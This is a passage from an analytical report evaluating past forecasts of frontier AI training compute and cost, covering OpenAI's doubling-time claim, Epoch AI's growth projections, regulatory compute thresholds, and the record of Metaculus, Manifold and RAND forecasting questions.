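The January 2022 paper was right to reject the 3.4-month doubling time, but growth had already slowed by then. It also concluded that developers would soon struggle to use ever more compute, so AI progress would come to depend more on efficient algorithms and hardware and less on scale. Instead, compute growth sped up. The largest known training run grew about 1.3-fold a year between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, about 2.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021, and about five-fold a year from then to Grok 4.

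In their January 2022 report, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser called traffic between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Megatron-Turing NLG had used 4,480 chips. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months after the report and, if the leaked details are accurate, trained it on about 25,000 chips.

Lohn and Musser came much closer when they didn't use the trend. They assumed that GPT-4 would have a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3, applied OpenAI's equations for the least compute that a model of a given size needs, and got at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days. Epoch AI's estimate for the real GPT-4 is equivalent to about 243,000. They had guessed the model's size, so the result was partly luck, but it was within a factor of two, while the trendline for the same month was 85 times too high.

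### What larger samples showed

In the first published check on the trend, a short piece titled *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added recent large models to OpenAI's chart. He found less than one doubling of training compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. He calculated that staying on the trend would take a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

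Whether the trend had continued could depend heavily on the estimate for one system. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov thought that calculation had misread how DeepMind trained its many versions of the program, and got 2.0 × 10^23. A commenter on his post then pointed out that he had confused chips with boards that hold several chips, and put the figure at 6 × 10^22, one-fortieth of the earliest figure.

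Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022, eight times as many as Amodei and Hernandez, and divided them into three periods:

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
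| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

They also repeated OpenAI's measurement over the same period. For the 31 systems in their data between AlexNet and AlphaZero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. So 3.4 months was a fair description of 2012 to 2017, but much less exact than a single figure suggests. Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025 gives 1.6 × 10^33 FLOP with a 2.8-month doubling time and 5 × 10^27 FLOP with a 6.2-month doubling time. The lower figure is only ten times Grok 4's compute, and it would fall below Grok 4's if the starting point were as low as Lohn and Musser's.

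Sevilla and colleagues found that after AlphaZero, training compute for regular-scale models kept doubling every 4.2 months, close to OpenAI's rate, while growth for large-scale models slowed to a doubling every 8.7 months. Their preferred explanation is that a separate group of large-scale models appeared in late 2015, using two to three orders of magnitude more training compute than the rest. Fitting one trend to both groups makes that one-time jump look like steady growth. Leaving out the large-scale models lengthens the doubling time for the period OpenAI studied from 3.7 to 4.5 months.

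This explanation rests on a loose definition of large-scale models. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these models by eye, then chose a statistical cutoff to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Other reasonable cutoffs changed the doubling time only slightly, to between 10.3 and 11.6 months. A second estimate, which uses only models that set a record for training compute, depends on whether the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. With them, the doubling time for 2016 to 2022 is one year in the paper's text but 8.5 months in its table. It is 7.5 months if they are excluded.

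The slower rate was no better as a forecast. Applied to Megatron-Turing NLG, the 9.9-month doubling time gives 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP for July 2025, about one-eighteenth of what Grok 4 used. The 5.7-month rate for regular-scale models gives 2.9 × 10^26, which is too low by less than a factor of two. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slowdown among large models might be noise. Anyone who took the 9.9-month doubling time as the new long-run rate in 2022 would have underestimated later growth, the opposite of the mistake people made in 2018.

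### Why the trend broke

The rate was uncertain because the sample was small and some of the data points were rough estimates. Amodei and Hernandez put Google's Neural Machine Translation system of 2016 at 79 petaFLOPS-days, about 13,600 times AlexNet, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months over the four years between the two systems. But they had multiplied their hardware-based estimate by about 32 to allow for the larger dataset behind the commercial version. That factor was a guess, halfway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale. Without it, the doubling time is about 5.5 months.

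The Go programs distorted the forecast more than the estimate of past growth, because the translation system alone implies nearly the same growth rate. AlphaGo Zero used about 24 times as much compute as the translation system and was about 50 times above Lohn and Musser's trend line. Anyone who projected forward from AlphaGo Zero treated an exceptional project as a typical large training run, which accounts for most of the difference between the two columns of projections above.

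Neither of these explains why growth at the frontier nearly stopped. A better explanation is that researchers had started with very little compute. Training AlexNet took two graphics cards less than six days, or about 11 chip-days. Neural Architecture Search, a later system on OpenAI's chart, ran on 800 chips for 28 days, or 22,400 chip-days. It used about 2,000 times as much chip time, on chips less than three times as fast. Repeating that increase would have meant running 1.6 million of the same chips for four weeks. By 2017 the leading projects had already moved from desktop machines to large clusters, and researchers could make that move only once.

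Analyses by Carey and by Lohn and Musser showed that cost made the trend impossible in the long run, but cost explains the first miss less well. Keeping up with Lohn and Musser's line in May 2020 would have cost $9.4 million with perfectly efficient chips and perhaps $20 million to $30 million in practice, which large technology companies could easily afford. By the end of 2021 the same line required around $1 billion at realistic efficiency, about twice the cost of Grok 4's run four years later. So in 2020 developers probably had the money to spend more but lacked a reason to. Amodei and Hernandez had attached the condition of sufficient economic incentive, which Brockman left out.

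Sevilla and colleagues also suggest some temporary causes, including the difficulty of building software and clusters for very large models and the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when graphics cards in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times the list price. Faster growth afterwards is consistent with these explanations, but also with companies changing their view of what such models were worth, and the compute figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

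### How long people went on using it

OpenAI published an addendum to the post in November 2019. By then, the trend implied a training run using more than 160 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The addendum included new data for 1959 to 2012, but its revised chart still ended with the game-playing programs of 2017. OpenAI said it was "very uncertain" about the future but saw many reasons why the trend could continue.

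In January 2022, Lohn and Musser were still basing projections on the 3.4-month doubling time. They wrote that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, although by their own figures GPT-3 was already a factor of 5.5 below it. In the 44 months between the original post and their report, the trend implied growth of almost 8,000-fold, while the compute used in the largest known training run grew about seven-fold.

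## Has Epoch AI's projection of four- to five-fold yearly growth held?

In May 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in large training runs was growing four- to five-fold a year, less than half the rate that a 3.4-month doubling time implies. They recommended that range as a baseline for forecasts. Fourteen months later, xAI released Grok 4, whose estimated training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP was within the range projected at that growth rate. No known run has been larger since, so the largest known run is far below the projection for late 2026, though a developer may have completed a larger one without disclosing it.

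### What Sevilla and Roldán measured

Sevilla and Roldán had compute estimates for 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, more than three times as many as in Epoch AI's 2022 analysis. A model counted as notable if its paper had over 1,000 citations, it set a record on a recognized test, it had historical importance or many people used a product built on it. They plotted each model's compute on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the growth factor. They calculated the intervals by repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data (the bootstrap method).

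They did this for several groups. "Frontier" models are those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models, recent years | from about 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
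| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3 | 2.5 to 10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9 | 3.8 to 6.1 |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1 | 4.8 to 10.1 |

These are 90 percent intervals, although the article's own summary labels those for the ten largest language models and for Meta as 80 percent.

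The four- to five-fold figure depends on a judgment about which of these rows matter. Sevilla and Roldán set aside the 9.5-fold growth of language models because those models had started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. They caught up around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and growth among the largest language models then fell to about five-fold. Sevilla and Roldán also set aside the 10.9-fold growth of OpenAI's main GPT models, an estimate based on five models with an interval of 4.0 to 62.6.

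The growth estimate depends more on which models and years are included than on the statistical uncertainty. A single trend fitted to all frontier models since 2010 gives 5.3-fold growth per year, but a fit that allows the rate to change gives only 4.2-fold growth after 2018, and the two intervals barely overlap. Epoch AI's 2022 definition of a large-scale model would have given 3.7-fold growth. Changing the cutoff from the top ten models to anything between the top five and the top 20 made little difference. Five-fold yearly growth produces 25% more compute than four-fold growth after one year, and 3.8 times as much after six.

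Sevilla and Roldán projected forward from GPT-3 at four- and five-fold yearly growth. They got 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, against an estimated 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for December 2023, against an estimated 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Both models were in the data that produced the rates, so the agreement mainly shows that the rates fit that data. With only the data available in June 2020, the same method gives yearly growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. A forecaster using those rates in 2020 would have projected between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP for December 2023. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra falls within that range, which spans a factor of 16.

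### From a fitted trend to 2030

Sevilla and Roldán expected the growth to continue in the near future "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs". Three months later, in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI started from a trend of four-fold yearly growth and examined whether it was technically possible to sustain until the end of the decade. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Six years of four-fold growth from Gemini Ultra would reach almost exactly that size in December 2029.

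This was a claim about feasibility. Whether anyone would attempt such a run depended, in Epoch AI's view, on companies' willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, which the study did not try to predict. It estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
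| Power spread over several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computation | no supply figure | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is the tightest constraint. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 27 MW of installed capacity. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. Every constraint except the delays has a range that starts below 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so the pessimistic end of any one of them would prevent a run of that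 size.

In September 2025, Epoch AI went beyond calling continued growth feasible and predicted in *AI in 2030* that "exponential growth will likely continue to 2030 across all key trends", including training compute. The main risks the report lists are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. It also notes that growth could speed up if AI systems take over much of AI research.

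Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph reached a lower limit by studying how chips exchange data. As more chips work on one run, more data has to move within and between them every second, until the chips spend most of their time waiting. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarizes their paper, runs of up to three months cannot efficiently exceed 2 × 10^28 FLOP with present technology. That is a tenth of the 2030 figure, mostly because the 2030 study allowed runs of up to nine months and assumed better hardware. If the largest runs keep growing four- to five-fold a year from Grok 4, they will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP between late 2027 and early 2028, so developers would need longer runs or better chips well before 2030.

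### Grok 4 as a test

Gemini Ultra was the largest known training run when Sevilla and Roldán published their estimate, so a test on later data naturally starts with it. Over the 19 months from December 2023 to July 2025, four-fold yearly growth would have multiplied its compute by 9.0, and five-fold growth by 12.8. The table repeats the calculation starting from earlier record runs.

| Starting run | Projection for July 2025 at four-fold (FLOP) | At five-fold (FLOP) | Growth factor that leads to Grok 4 |
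|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.0 |
| Minerva, June 2022 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 4.3 |

Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is within the range projected from Gemini Ultra, slightly below the range projected from GPT-4, and above the range projected from Minerva, the run just before GPT-4. GPT-4 was an unusually large jump, so later growth looks slow when measured from it. Even the five-fold projection from Gemini Ultra is less than two months ahead of the outcome. The worst five-fold projection, from GPT-3, is too high by a factor of 2.5, or about seven months of growth. Only the last row is close to a true out-of-sample test, because Sevilla and Roldán had already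 seen most of the growth in the other rows.

The range was also more accurate than three other projections that a reader could have made from the same article in May 2024. A forecast of no change from Gemini Ultra would have been ten times too low. The 2.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI had found for large-scale models in 2022 gives 1.9 × 10^26, which is 2.7 times too low, and the 9.5-fold growth of language models gives 1.8 × 10^27, which is 3.5 times too high.

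This is only one outcome, and the compute figures for both models are estimates. If Gemini Ultra used half or twice the compute that Epoch AI estimates, the yearly growth factor to Grok 4 would be 6.6 or 2.8 instead of 4.3. If Grok 4 used the 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP that typical chip utilization implies, the factor would be between 2.8 and 4.0. The comparison is therefore good evidence against both stagnation and ten-fold yearly growth, but it can't distinguish three-fold from five-fold.

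### One company's record, and GPT-5

xAI trained both Grok 3 and Grok 4. Whether other developers kept up with the trend depends mostly on which estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. On the first, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the largest known run outside xAI by July 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI puts at a "Speculative" 1.5 × 10^26, and growth since Gemini Ultra was only two-fold a year. On the later one, 4 × 10^26, it was 3.7-fold.

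GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had meant to be GPT-5. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute to continue this pattern.

Epoch AI's explanation starts with post-training. It roughly estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. Because post-training was still cheap, spending more on it improved a model more than spending more on pretraining did.

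That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but a larger model with the new post-training might have been even better. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time to train one. Post-training at GPT-4.5's scale needs many experiments, which are slower on big models, and a large supply of high-quality tasks to train on. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

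GPT-5 fits a wider pattern. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. The five-fold trend describes the models that used the most compute, which were often not the best ones. Applying it to the leading model of each year from 2023 to 2025 would have given estimates that were far too high.

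Epoch AI regarded the slowdown as temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute ten-fold every four months. At that pace, post-training would soon make up most of a model's compute, and further increases would require a larger total run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. AFP reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

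### Sixteen months without a new record

At four- to five-fold yearly growth from Grok 4, the largest training run would use 3.2 to 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but no public estimate for any model comes near that. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, maximum training compute has grown only 2.2-fold a year since Gemini Ultra, about half the projected rate.

There have been gaps this long before. GPT-3 held the record for 17 months until Megatron-Turing NLG, and Gemini Ultra held it for 14 months until Grok 3. The record rises in jumps, so the projection will look worse if tested just before a jump than just after one. Jumps can also come close together, as when Grok 4 came out only five months after Grok 3. But chance alone becomes a less convincing explanation with each month that passes without a new record.

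Missing information better explains the apparent slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Its hardware estimates show no slowdown. OpenAI's computing power grew roughly four-fold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. xAI's Colossus 2 alone could complete a run as large as the trend implies in about three months. Companies therefore had the equipment to stay on the trend, but it is unclear whether they used it for one large run or for experiments, post-training and serving customers.

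Epoch AI still estimates that training compute has grown five-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to six-fold, but this does not settle whether its projection has held. The measure has changed slightly since 2024 and now covers the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest. Epoch AI's page of trends, updated in November 2026, puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which takes 5.7 years at five-fold a year. The fitted data therefore probably end in 2025, so the update is not evidence that growth continued in 2026.

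### Why Epoch AI expects growth to slow

One limit on growth is the length of a training run. Epoch AI found that the training time of 38 frontier language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5. This can't go on for long, because a developer who has committed chips and methods to a run can't use better ones that appear while it is under way. The best length depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. If a run must finish by a certain date, starting it earlier by a time *T* gives computing time in proportion to *T* but means using technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−*gT*), where *g* is the combined rate of improvement. The product of *T* and this factor is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same price, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40 a year, and the best length is 0.71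 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI's interval for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and it expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, yearly growth in training compute would fall from five-fold to about 3.6-fold. The drop could be larger. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and removing a third of five-fold growth on a logarithmic scale leaves 2.9-fold growth. Developers could make up for the drop by using more chips at once.

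Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every ten-fold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting up to $30 million of chips takes almost no time, buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and building a new $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, a company would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Longer projects also delay investors' decisions, because investors want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next. OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to about 2035. Epoch AI also says the effect of lead times may be only half as strong.

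Observed building times are so far close to the assumptions. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track how long large US sites take to reach one gigawatt after construction starts, and puts the figure at 2.1 years. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus data center in 122 days.

The lead-time argument concerns a company's total compute. Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that training runs could still grow five-fold a year for another one to two years if developers gave them a larger share of that total. Final runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest run grows five-fold, the run's share doubles every year. Starting from 10 percent, it passes 50 percent in less than two and a half years, after which the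 run can't grow much faster than the total.

Epoch AI described a related limit in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Their growth would then have to slow to the rate at which manufacturers can supply chips. For four-fold growth to continue, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

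### How many models pass the thresholds

Growth in the largest training run also affects regulation, because governments use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed these thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

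Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute for AI work, growing 4.1-fold a year. That number is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assumed that 40 percent of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when about 90 percent typically went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Running this 1,000 times with varying assumptions gave a median and a 90 percent interval for each year:

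| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Over 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Over 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, every observed count was within their intervals. They had fitted the model to the same years, so this is weak evidence of its accuracy on new data.

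Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP looks about right so far. They cite 24 such models at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI found 33 by mid-2025, plus 22 more that it could not rule out. At the same pace, the confirmed total would have been about 42 by the end of 2025, close to Kumar and Manning's median of 45. Counting all the uncertain models would give 55 by mid-2025, still below the top of their interval for the end of that year.

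The count of models above 10^26 is much less certain. Epoch AI's list has two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, but it ends before Grok 4. Adding Grok 4 and using the later estimate for GPT-4.5 brings the total to four, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025 but below their median of 7. The true number may be higher, because the list has no compute estimates for some leading 2025 models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

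Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month after Kumar and Manning's forecast, projected more models. Its median scenario assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028, a year before Kumar and Manning's median reaches 80. Later versions of a model built on the same training run do not count separately. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress stops investment from growing once companies finish the clusters under construction, and only about three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. That scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and the known record is closer to it than to the median. If secrecy explains the gap, the median scenario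 could still be correct, but outsiders could not confirm it.

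## How accurate were forecasting platforms and tournaments on training compute and cost?

The Metaculus community's median was within a factor of two of the outcome on every numerical question about compute or cost whose result is known. Most of these forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Participants in a large 2022 tournament forecast further ahead and expected spending on the largest training run to grow by between 6 and 20 percent a year. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it was growing 2.4-fold a year.

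### The questions that resolved to a number

| Quantity | Forecasters | Median | Middle half | Outcome | Outcome ratio | Time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run to about the end of 2021 (petaFLOPS-days) | 43 | 16,980 | 7,718 to 37,330 | 13,500 | 0.8 | 0.1 years ahead |
| GPT-4's training compute (FLOP) | 46 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 0.3 years behind |
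| Most expensive run of 2023 | 17 | $128 million | $60 million to $214 million | $178 million | 1.4 | 0.3 years behind |

The time errors assume five-fold yearly growth for compute and 3.5-fold for cost.

The question about the largest run opened on January 14, 2021, when GPT-3 held the record with 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. A forecast of no change would have been 3.7 times too low. Extending GPT-3's compute at OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 175,000 petaFLOPS-days by the end of the year, 13 times too high. The community's median was 26 percent too high. Forecasters probably settled on it before Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. They put a 25 percent chance on a record below 7,718 petaFLOPS-days, which anyone who knew about that run would have ruled out because it had used more compute.

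The outcome of 13,500 petaFLOPS-days is uncertain. In its data on training clusters, Epoch AI puts Megatron-Turing NLG at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 9,950 petaFLOPS-days. That would lower the outcome ratio to 0.6, but the result would still be inside the middle half.

For GPT-4, the 46 participants in Metaculus' *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* also did better than simple rules. Repeating Minerva's compute, the largest known before GPT-4, would have given a forecast nearly eight times too low, and adding nine months of five-fold annual growth would have left it 2.3 times too low. The middle half of the forecast spans a factor of six, so forecasters evidently had no reliable inside information. The outcome is the same as Epoch AI's estimate, which OpenAI has never confirmed. The leaked hardware details allow for as much as 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4 used that much, the forecast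 was 2.5 times too low and the outcome was just above the middle half.

The accuracy of the cost forecast depends far more on how cost is defined. The question opened on June 19, 2023, and Metaculus had settled it by the end of 2024, so the $178 million must refer to 2023. Cottier and colleagues' highest amortized cost for that year is $40 million, for GPT-4. If Google had rented chips at the price per operation implied by GPT-4's cloud rental cost of about $80 million, Gemini Ultra would have cost about $190 million. Metaculus therefore probably used a rental-price estimate. Judged by amortized cost, the forecast would have been three times too high, and the outcome would have been below the forecast's middle half.

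Traders had the same difficulty on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that users write. On the question *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024?*, one commenter argued that a billion-dollar run was implausible because GPT-4 had cost about $60 million. Another asked whether that figure included engineers' salaries and data purchases, which counted in this market, and whether test runs counted too.

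Forecasts for later years on the Metaculus cost question look too high so far. The next two medians were $379 million and $873 million, and the gap of a little over two-fold is consistent with their being forecasts for 2024 and 2025. If so, Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million would be 0.6 times the 2025 median and below the middle half of forecasts, which started at $625 million. An undisclosed run may have cost more.

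All three outcomes in the table fell in the middle half of the community's forecast distribution. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated community would see this about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that the intervals were too wide.

Metaculus also gives each forecast a Peer score, which compares it with the other participants' forecasts. The community's score was positive on all three questions in the table, and highest on cost, at 65. Combining forecasts evidently helped, even with only 17 people.

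In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed 69 resolved questions from a set that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, and found that forecasters had overestimated progress on compute. The compute questions concerned chips' performance per dollar and the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Prieto doubted that the supercomputer figures were relevant, because those machines mostly run numerical simulations.

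### Matching outcomes to dates

Metaculus' group of questions on the largest AI training run covers several dates, three of which resolved at 13,500, 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days. An October 2024 version of the page showed the 2021 forecast beside the outcome of 321,000. If the two correspond, the forecast was 19 times too low, a gap equal to 1.8 years of growth.

The pairing is almost certainly a display error. The community's Baseline score, which compares a forecast with a flat one, is +26.7 both on that version and on the one with 13,500. If the forecast had quartiles of 7,718 and 37,330, its density at 321,000 would be roughly a twentieth of its density at the median, which is well below a flat forecast, and the score would have been negative.

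Two of the dates can be inferred quite closely from model releases. The outcome of 13,500 fits a date between Megatron-Turing NLG's announcement in October 2021 and the release of PaLM, which used more compute, in April 2022. The outcome of 31,700 fits a date between Minerva's release in June 2022 and GPT-4's in March 2023. Deadlines around the ends of 2021 and 2022 fit these ranges.

The date for the figure of 321,000 petaFLOPS-days is harder to determine. It must be after GPT-4's release and before October 2024, because the figure equals 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times Minerva's compute. That is 1.3 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about half its estimate for Gemini Ultra. If Metaculus set the deadline around the end of 2023, Gemini Ultra should have counted, but whoever resolved the question may have used a different estimate or considered only GPT-4.

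In October 2024 the group also had an open forecast with a median of 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The forecast is probably for the end of 2030, when Metaculus plans to resolve the group. If so, the community expected much slower growth than Epoch AI did. Compute would need to grow only 1.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level to reach that median by the end of 2030. Even the 75th percentile, 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days, is about half of the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible.

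### Who decides what happened

Some forecasts were harder to score because of how the platforms settled them. On a 2019 Metaculus question, 68 forecasters gave a 70 percent chance to a training run of 6 × 10^23 operations. The question resolved as No in February 2020, and no known run passed that mark until Megatron-Turing NLG, almost two years after the deadline.

DeepMind unveiled AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, a week after the question opened. The first outside estimate of AlphaStar's compute was four times the threshold, but later corrections lowered it to a tenth of the threshold. The first estimate may partly explain the high probability, since the question would have resolved Yes if Metaculus had accepted it.

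The 32 forecasters on the annulled question gave a 90 percent chance that the US government would deem a model to have passed 10^26 FLOP. By Epoch AI's count, the first model above that mark was Grok 3, which xAI released a month after the annulment and more than ten months before the question's deadline. The forecasters seem to have been right about compute, but they got no credit because the question depended on a government finding. A tally of only scored questions omits this apparent success.

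In the Metaculus question *Amplified forecasting* (2020), 23 participants predicted what a person named only as Buck would forecast for the largest training run before 2030, once he had read their comments. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, although settling it did not require measuring any compute.

On September 17, 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on whether a US or non-US entity will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 1, 2027. Participants give separate probabilities for US and non-US developers. RAND's team will resolve the question without depending on a government, using developers' statements first, then Epoch AI's estimates, and consulting experts or other research organizations if there are neither. If training compute had grown four- to five-fold a year from Grok 4, a model would have passed the threshold around the end of 2025,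 but no known model has.

Under RAND's rules, the outcome still depends heavily on uncertain estimates. An estimate that Epoch AI labels "Speculative" counts as much as a confident one. If a developer releases a model without disclosing its compute, RAND waits for Epoch AI's estimate, but Epoch AI has no figure for several leading models from 2025. RAND will also void the question if new information shows that someone had already passed 10^27 FLOP before it opened. Doubling the current estimate for Grok 4 would be enough, and Epoch AI later replaced its first estimate for GPT-4.5 with one six times as high. A downward revision for Grok 4 is more likely, though, given how many chip-hours xAI used.

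A Manifold market, *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, would instead resolve on figures from OpenAI or, failing that, on the first credible estimate in Epoch AI's database. Under the same rule, a market on GPT-4.5 would have resolved on the first estimate, not the later one. In June 2025, two months before GPT-5's release, traders gave a 60 percent chance that it would use more than 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, so traders probably favored values that were too high. They had expected GPT-5 to follow the pattern of earlier GPT models and missed the shift to post-training.

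### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

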